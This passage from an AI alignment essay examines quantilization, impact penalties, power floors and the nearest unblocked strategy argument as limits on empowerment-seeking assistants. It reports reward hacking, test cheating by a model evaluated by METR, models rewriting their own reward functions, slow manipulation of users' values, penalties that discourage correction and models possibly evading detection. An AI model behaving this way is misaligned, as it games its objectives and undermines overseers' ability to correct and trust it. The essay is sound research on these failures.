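Repeated choices also weaken the limit that quantilization provides. Suppose rebuilding takes six steps, such as ordering materials and hiring a crew, and a helper would take each step independently 10% of the time. The helper would complete all six once in a million attempts. If each step is the highest-scoring option when its turn comes, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% is certain to complete all six. Sampling whole plans would restore the tenfold limit, but the assistant would need a trusted distribution over plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions by assuming that costs are independent, and it provides an efficient algorithm for a finite set of states. Its results are mathematical, and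 it does not test a trained assistant.

#### What the score leaves out

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilization has the best guarantee. He divided an action's real value into the part the score measures and a hidden part, and assumed that the helper's average hidden loss is limited. If the hidden part can be very bad but not very good, quantilization has the best guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either plain maximization or plain imitation has a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

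Hidden benefits matter because they can cancel hidden losses in the helper's average. If half of the helper's actions have a hidden value of +100 and half −100, the average is 0. If a quantilizer's top-scoring actions all come from the bad half, its average is −100, which is worse than any multiple of the helper's average.

Quantilizing an empowerment score can make a rare, harmful action much more likely. Suppose a helper leaves a fence at the top of the stairs 99% of the time and removes it 1% of the time. Channel capacity is highest without the fence, so a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of the helper's actions removes it 10% of the time. This is a tenfold increase, the largest possible at that threshold. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% always removes the fence.

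Adding a bonus for resembling the helper is no substitute. *When to use quantilization* points out that an assistant that maximizes a weighted sum of score and resemblance still tends to choose one best action, whose hidden loss may be unlimited.

#### Tests and costs

Carey tried quantilizers in three simple games with flawed scores. In one, the goal was to make a simulated body hop forwards, but the score rewarded leaning forwards, and a reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers imitated only the highest-scoring human recordings. By the true measure, they did better than the reinforcement learner in all three games. They did clearly better than plain imitation in the hopping game but somewhat worse in the other two, one of which was a pinball game, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

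The guarantee assumes access to the whole distribution, but recordings are a small sample of it. The pinball data contained 380 recordings, so the top 1% would be about four.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that weaker optimization is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it restricts an agent's planning on every task, safe or not. The report is more favourable to shortening the planning horizon, and cites a 2025 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which language-model agents avoided multi-step reward hacking when trained with short-sighted optimization and feedback based on an overseer's approval. If such an agent hired a crew to build a house, the score for the finished house would not count towards its reward for hiring them. But an empowering assistant needs a long horizon to see that a fence or a dead-end corridor leaves the person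 better off. With a short horizon, the overseer would have to make that judgement, which includes estimating what the person is likely to want.

### Penalties for changing the world

An impact penalty leaves the assistant free to maximize but subtracts a charge for side effects:

total reward = r − λ · d(s; s′)

Here r is the ordinary reward, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the distance between the two states, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

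Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base d on what the agent can still bring about. R(x; y) is the agent's best chance of getting from state x to state y, discounted for delay. Relative reachability is the average loss across all states:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

where the sum runs over every state y and |S| is the number of states. Breaking a hundred vases therefore costs more than breaking one. A simpler measure, which asks only whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty in both cases.

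Attainable utility preservation replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found that it produced cautious but effective behaviour even when they generated those functions at random. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation it is

d = (1/|𝓡|) Σ | V(s′) − V(s) |

where 𝓡 is the set of reward functions, the sum runs over that set, and V is the most the agent could earn under each function. This penalizes gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses.

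#### Choosing the baseline

Using the starting state, the obvious baseline, makes the agent responsible for everyone else's changes. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a hungry customer is about to eat a sushi dish on a conveyor belt. The agent takes the dish away because eating it is irreversible. A household assistant with this baseline would have a reason to stop its user from knocking down a wall.

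An inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline the agent lets the customer eat, but it may also undo its own useful work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to make the world match the baseline again.

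A stepwise baseline is what would have happened if the agent had kept its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one. Each change is penalized once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a good deed. To catch delayed damage, the two worlds are also compared as they would develop if the agent then did nothing more. In Krakovna and colleagues' small grid worlds, both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided all of these failures when combined with the stepwise baseline.

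The advantage may not carry over to an assistant that collects a score for the user's power at every step. Suppose the old house stands in half of all the states the assistant can bring about now, and the assistant couldn't restore it after rebuilding. Rebuilding then gives d = 0.5, so at λ = 10 the penalty is 5 bits. Under a stepwise baseline, the assistant incurs this penalty once, while the extra 3 bits of power per step are worth 300 bits at a discount factor of 0.99, so it rebuilds. Under an inaction baseline, it incurs the penalty at every step, which exceeds the 3 bits it gains, so it leaves the house alone. The assistant also has less reason to undo its good deeds than the agent with the vase, since undoing them would end the extra power it collects. But the inaction baseline has the same problem as value-shift penalties, which is that over years the imagined world without the assistant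 becomes very different from the real one.

#### Whose abilities count

Both measures concern what the agent can do and, as Heitzig and Potham note, don't measure human capability. An assistant that locks its user out of a room but keeps the key can still bring about every state it could before, so relative reachability doesn't penalize it.

A more capable assistant can also reverse more of its actions, which lowers the penalty for them. If it could restore the old house in 100 steps, then with a discount factor of 0.999 the penalty d falls from 0.5 to at most 0.05. At λ = 10, the penalty term is at most half a bit per step, so the assistant rebuilds even under the inaction baseline. The user couldn't restore the house alone, but the formula doesn't take the user's abilities into account.

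The penalty can even discourage correction. Attainable utility preservation penalizes the assistant for giving the user a new off switch, because the switch reduces what the assistant can attain. It would also penalize the assistant for disabling an existing one, because that increases what the assistant can attain. Relative reachability does not penalize the increase itself.

A designer could base the penalty on the user's chance of reaching each goal instead of the agent's. Penalizing every change would then discourage the assistant from increasing that chance, which is its purpose. Penalizing only the losses, goal by goal, would suit the assistant better. This penalty would count the 100 goals the user loses in the rebuild, even though the total rises by 7,000. It would still have the power measure's weaknesses, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give it.

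#### Setting the price from experience

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address that last problem. Several overseers, such as smaller AI models, score each action, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and their scores for a safe default action. The method then adjusts λ after every action:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the acceptable average loss, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 1%, one full violation raises λ by as much as 99 safe actions lower it. They prove that the long-run average loss stays at or below α, even in adversarial conditions, provided that the default action is safe and someone observes each loss.

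In tests, weaker overseers restrained a deliberately misaligned coding agent and reduced ethical violations in text-based games, with violation rates close to the targets. These results are much stronger evidence than a grid world provides, but they concern general oversight, not empowerment. The guarantee also covers only an average, so some violations can occur before λ adjusts. That is acceptable when the harm is faulty code, but much less so when it is demolished houses.

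### A floor under people's power

The constraint that Heitzig and Potham suggest for an assistant with some other objective, such as helping with inferred goals, permits an action only if long-term power would be at least as high as if everyone's combined power stayed at its present level. For one person, with ξ, η and ρ all set to 1 and N effective goals now, the condition is

E[ Σₜ γᵣᵗ / Nₜ ] ≤ 1 / ( N(1 − γᵣ) )

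where Nₜ is the number of effective goals at each later step, starting with the next one. For the user with 1,000 goals and γᵣ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.1.

A floor on human power is attractive because the assistant gains nothing by pushing power far above it, so it has no reason to rebuild the house just to raise the score. But when the floor conflicts with its other objective, the assistant has a reason to find actions whose effects on power the model overestimates.

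The floor doesn't forbid the rebuild either. With 8,000 goals the left-hand side is only 0.0125, far enough below the limit to allow some risk. Even if the rebuild could leave the user with a single goal permanently, the rule permits it as long as the chance of that is below about 1 in 1,140. The condition only has to hold on average, so a likely gain can offset a small chance of ruin.

In other cases the floor is too strict. If illness will reduce the user's power whatever the assistant does, every action breaks the rule, including doing nothing. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such constraints may be impossible to satisfy. In this version, the floor also rises with the user's power, so once the user has a house that allows 8,000 goals, the assistant may not help them move to a simple cottage. Fixing the floor at its original level would allow the move, but it would also let the assistant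 take away everything the user had gained since.

Heitzig and Potham propose the rule without analysing how an assistant would act under it, and they haven't tested it.

A designer could instead rank the objectives, with the user's ability to correct the assistant first. In a strict ranking, though, the lower objectives would never count in practice, a fault Salge and Polani found in Asimov's laws of robotics. Treating correction as a condition that the assistant either meets or doesn't would avoid this. But an assistant could meet that condition and still rebuild the house while the user was at work, because the off switch would work and the user would have given no order for it to disobey. To forbid that, the condition would have to require permission for large or irreversible changes, and somebody would have to define which changes those are.

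### When the user asks for the new house

A good limit should stop the assistant from rebuilding the house unasked but let it do so on request. Suppose the request doesn't change the estimated gain of 3 bits and the assistant has made no earlier commitment to obey. Using the settings above, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Nobody asked | The user asked |
|---|---|---|
| Soft maximization, β = 5 | rebuilds 97% of the time | rebuilds 97% of the time |
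| Soft maximization, β = 1 | rebuilds 0.8% of the time | rebuilds 0.8% of the time |
| Quantilizer, top 10%, one choice | rebuilds at most 0.001% of the time | rebuilds |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline, old house can't be restored | doesn't rebuild | doesn't rebuild |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline, old house can be restored | rebuilds | rebuilds |
| Relative reachability, stepwise baseline | rebuilds | rebuilds |
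| Power floor | depends on the other objective | depends on the other objective |

Only the quantilizer gets both cases right by itself, because human helpers rarely rebuild a house unasked but often agree to do it when the owner wants it. If they agree at least 10% of the time and rebuilding has the highest score, rebuilding fills the whole top 10% and the quantilizer always agrees. The information that separates the two cases comes from the record of how people respond to one another's wishes, not from the empowerment score.

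## The nearest unblocked strategy argument

Many fixes to empowerment measures stop one way of gaming the score but leave a similar one open. For example, an assistant that no longer gets credit for a log of keystrokes can encode the keystrokes in a document's spacing instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped introduce the idea of corrigibility, argued that designers should expect this whenever they patch a flawed objective by penalizing its bad results one at a time.

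He made the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. His example is an AI whose objective is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with chores. Once it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers subtract 100 points for that. It moves on to cocaine, then to a new drug that nobody has banned, then to paying people to administer heroin, and then to advertising it. The programmers penalize each plan, and the AI goes back to its chores. Everything seems fine until it works out how to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates. By then it is too capable for anyone to change its objective against its will.

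### Steps and assumptions

The argument has five steps:

1. An objective gives an unwanted plan the highest score.
2. Designers add a penalty that removes this plan.
3. The features that earned the plan its score still earn points.
4. A similar plan has the same features, is also unwanted, outscores every acceptable plan, and falls outside the penalty.
5. The AI finds the similar plan and carries it out.

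The first two steps describe the designers' situation, and the third holds as long as the penalty applies to the plan and not to the features that made it score well. In the last two, Yudkowsky assumes that almost every real-world problem offers too many options for anyone to describe all the plans that resemble a banned one, and that the AI searches for whatever scores best. A further assumption is that a plan with a similar score will do similar harm. This is true of heroin and cocaine, but a good comedy show also makes people happy and does far less harm.

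Yudkowsky adds that the problem arises only if designers can't specify exactly what they want. Nobody can list all the good moves in chess, but the rules define a win exactly, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of corrections.

A penalty is more likely to miss at least one unwanted plan when there are many of them. Suppose it has a 99% chance of covering each unwanted plan that outscores the best acceptable one, independently of the others. The chance that it covers them all is 90% if there are ten such plans, 37% if there are 100, and only 0.004% if there are 1,000. A more capable AI can consider more plans, so a penalty that worked in testing may fail later.

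If a single rule instead covers either all the plans or none, the chance of full coverage is 99% however many plans there are. Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls this "correlated coverage" and suggests that finding parts of the problem where it holds could be the central task of alignment research.

### Repairs to Harms's formula

Harms's formula for corrigibility is a useful case because he published his repairs along with the problems he and his readers found in them.

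| Repair | What it stopped | What was still possible afterwards | Is this a neighbour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the value distribution | rewards for making people's values random | rewriting values so that people give clearer orders | yes |
| Adding the similarity factor | most large, sudden changes to values | making people unlearn what the AI taught them | no, the factor created the incentive |
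| Comparing values only at the present moment | copying a propagandist's influence | changing values slowly, at almost no cost | yes |
| Dropping the subtracted term | rewards for ruining the world | serving typical values when orders are unclear | no, the subtracted term had cancelled the gain |

Slow manipulation is the clearest example of a nearby unblocked strategy. It changes people's values, which the similarity factor was meant to prevent, but in steps too small for the penalty to matter. Rewriting someone's values so that they give clearer orders is another example, since the AI still changes values to raise measured power.

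The other two problems fit the argument less well. Harms's measure of power gave the AI no reason to make people unlearn things until he multiplied it by the similarity factor. Serving typical values raised both terms of the original formula equally, so the AI gained nothing by it while the formula subtracted one from the other.

The flaw that led Harms to withdraw the formula also came from a repair. He had added the mismatch between actions and body language so that mind-reading servants wouldn't count as giving Alice power. Without that mismatch, poisoning her would have scored 0, well below obedience.

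An older case is similarly mixed. A commenter on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a reply to Yudkowsky's argument, describes Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for designing fleets in a naval wargame. Eurisko exploited a rule that let damaged ships trade places with ships held in reserve. The organizers changed the rule for 1982, but Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One was to have damaged ships sink themselves so that they wouldn't make the fleet less agile. This solved much the same problem as trading places, so it looks like a neighbouring strategy, but by Lenat's account the new rules had created the loophole.

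*Patch resistance* offers a second explanation for repeated failures, which covers new failures that don't resemble the one that was patched. What people want is complicated, so the highest-scoring plan under a simple objective will probably be bad, and after the objective is corrected, some other bad plan will probably score highest. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't predict where the next failure will appear. If similar and unrelated failures both count as support, almost any new failure confirms the argument.

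The distinction also affects how designers search for further flaws. They can look for the last exploit's neighbours by asking why it scored well, but to find unrelated mistakes they have to recheck the whole formula after every repair.

### Penalizing the reason

An early commenter on Yudkowsky's article, whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul, agreed with the reasoning but doubted that sensible people would build an AI to maximize an objective minus a list of penalties. He saw the problem as a reason to reject that design. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives would also maximize something over a large set of options. Paul's objection has limited force for empowerment, because Harms's formula and the proposals for maximizing channel capacity are explicit objectives of the kind he thought unworkable.

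Designers can also penalize something more general than a particular plan, such as any loss of a person's reachable goals. That penalty covers locked doors, broken tools and many other harms that nobody listed. Farquhar and colleagues go further by removing the credit an AI gets for changing someone's preferences. Their method defeats the argument's third step, because a similar way of changing preferences earns no more credit than the original. Its main weakness is harm that the AI causes as a side effect, which Yudkowsky's argument isn't about. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise recommends structural changes to training and rewards over ad hoc corrections of behaviour.

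A general penalty still has to be correct, and the similarity factor isn't, because it penalizes teaching as well as manipulation. Even if a penalty has gaps, an AI that doesn't always take the highest-scoring plan may never choose the nearest unblocked strategy.

The argument is weakest where designers can check every option. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the central square can confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. If a robot can only open and close four doors, its designer has 16 arrangements to check.

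*Countdown-Code* (2026) supports this reply with an experiment on a small task where a program can check whether a language model solved the problem or only gamed the score. In the most susceptible model tested, a flat penalty for detected gaming kept the gaming rate below 20% and preserved real performance. Removing examples of gaming from the model's earlier training data worked better, keeping the rate near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Both methods depend on reliable checking, and it is much harder to check whether a conversation left someone with more control over their life.

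### Teaching the restriction by example

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes that an AI could learn a general restriction from specific ones. A cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its designers forbid it to break white vases. When it breaks a blue one, they add another rule. After several such rules, the robot should infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. The proposal leaves open whether enough examples would let an AI work out very different restrictions, such as not imprisoning children, and whether it might learn to manipulate people instead.

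A commenter argues that learning systems tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. The reply is that the simplest rule isn't always the intended one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that they come from the button. Similarly, if people rate an assistant on how much control they have, "make people feel in control" could fit the ratings better than "give people control".

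Yudkowsky expected examples to fall short because human concepts are more complicated than they seem. "Poisonous" is one word, but the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely intricate. This part of his case has weakened, since language models now use many such words well. But their success answers only half of the objection, because a system that understands a restriction may still fail to act on it.

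Harms now prefers training an AI on examples to using a formula, starting with familiar tasks and gradually relaxing the restrictions. Yudkowsky similarly advises letting an AI choose only from approved kinds of plan, rather than from all plans that aren't banned. The danger returns as developers relax the restrictions, because each step allows new plans that the examples may not cover.

The evidence on examples is mixed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment that trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some then rewrote their own reward function, although nobody had trained them to. This happened less than 1% of the time, and retraining on honest behaviour didn't eliminate it. According to the review, though, the training was artificial.

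*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's language models, describes a more practical use of examples. Xiaomi's coding agents sometimes copied a published fix instead of working out their own. The developers added training examples to discourage this and report that these examples improved the model's alignment. They also removed leaked solutions from the training tasks and kept looking for new exploits during training.

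### Cannell's denial

Cannell disagrees with the first step because he doesn't think an empowerment objective would give an unwanted plan the highest score. In an online discussion, another commenter doubted that the concept of empowerment would hold up under heavy optimization. Cannell answered that empowerment is "about as immune to Goodharting as you can get" (Goodharting means gaming a measure).

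When someone asked him to explain, he again claimed that the plans for all reasonable goals converge on empowerment, this time as optimization becomes stronger. An AI that maximized happiness might breed people to be docile and blissful, and one that maximized a company's share price might cause hyperinflation. One that maximized human empowerment would keep people alive and able to pursue whatever they turned out to value. He concluded that empowerment is, by definition, the best possible substitute for goals the AI doesn't know.

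But the best substitute can still be a poor one. An assistant can estimate channel capacity correctly and still lock a one-way door to keep its user from giving up options, or remove a fence from the top of the stairs. Cannell also described Goodharting, properly defined, as a measure of how far an objective departs from empowerment. Under that definition, no optimizer could game empowerment, even if maximizing it harmed the people it was supposed to help.

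In the same discussion, he conceded that any practical system must use an approximation, which people or machines might be able to game. This concession matters more than the dispute over the ideal quantity, since AvE, ESR and Empower all used approximations. Even if Cannell is right about exact empowerment, Yudkowsky's argument could apply to every assistant trained so far to increase it.

### Models that exploit their scoring

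Yudkowsky's argument also requires an AI that finds high-scoring plans its designers didn't intend. Current language models do this often enough to interfere with tests of their abilities. In June 2026, the evaluation organization METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR counted attempts that exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden strategies:

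| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, though it notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate.

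*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training models to reason by reinforcement learning raised their rate of gaming by 32% to 170% across four pairs of open models. Telling a model not to exploit particular features of its environment reduced gaming substantially but didn't eliminate it.

These results support the assumption about search, but they don't show that blocking an exploit leads to a similar one, because neither test repeatedly blocked exploits and retrained the model.

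### Whether patches remove exploits or move them

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to Yudkowsky's story. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated sets of rules, such as financial or immigration regulations. Some were based on real regulations with the later corrections removed. A language model proposed strategies and was rewarded for good results under the rules. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the program added a rule to close it, and training continued.

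The model rediscovered about 61% of the loopholes that regulators later closed, without being told to look for them. A version that was given the growing list of rules but didn't learn from its rewards found 43%. As Yudkowsky predicted, closing loopholes shifted the search to subtler ones, and rules written by language models often blocked an obvious exploit without removing the mechanism behind it.

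However, the setup made this outcome likely. A strategy that broke an existing rule earned nothing, while one that obeyed the rules and beat the previous best score earned a bonus, so the training directly rewarded finding strategies that the rules still allowed. The results show what happens when Yudkowsky's assumptions hold, but they are weaker evidence of how often real training satisfies them.

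Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, report a more favourable result. They trained language models to give counselling replies or write stories, with a reward model (a program that predicts which replies people will prefer) supplying the score. Every five training steps, a second language model looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour too much, and it could add one penalty. A third model checked every reply and subtracted 0.5 points for each penalty that applied. Separate tests of quality gave these scores:

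| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the reward model was the only objective, its score kept rising while quality fell. Adding penalties improved the results and reduced the decline, so repeated patching can be worthwhile even if it never produces a perfect objective. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps once penalized, but the most common ones persisted at low rates, and the list of penalties tended to grow.

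Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself. They supplemented the roughly 30,000 original comparisons with about 15,000 based on the exploits they had found, then trained a counselling model on the new scores. The scores again rose while quality eventually fell, and the bad habits were mostly different from the earlier ones. This is good evidence that a one-time correction moved the gaming to other habits. It is weaker evidence that the new habits were neighbours of the old ones, since they may come from separate faults in the reward model.

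One example suggests that penalizing some habits did little to discourage others. Under the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With evolving penalties, it rose in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered that opening.

Repeated patching worked here because the faults were visible and mild. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only penalize behaviour that has already appeared in training. That limitation is acceptable when the fault is a repetitive opening, but not when an assistant might give someone a destructive switch.

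### What would count against the argument

The argument would be much weaker if developers kept patching a system in a complex setting while making it more capable, and new exploits became rarer until they stopped. Baldo and colleagues' experiment lasted only 200 training steps and used a model of fixed size, so it can't settle this. A stronger test would be to patch a weak system and then check whether the same penalties still worked on a much more capable one.

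Researchers could test whether patches generalize by penalizing half of a list of known exploits during training and measuring how often the assistant uses the other half. If the unpenalized exploits also declined, the assistant would have learned more than to avoid the penalized ones. To test whether blocking one exploit leads to a similar one, researchers could ask people to predict the next exploit from the last. If new exploits resembled the blocked ones no more than other exploits did, repeated failures would be evidence of many separate flaws. Yudkowsky's explanation would then be wrong, though his pessimism about patching might still be right.

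METR warns that if later models show far fewer faults than GPT-5.6 Sol, they may have learned to avoid detection. It says that ruling this out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests don't provide.
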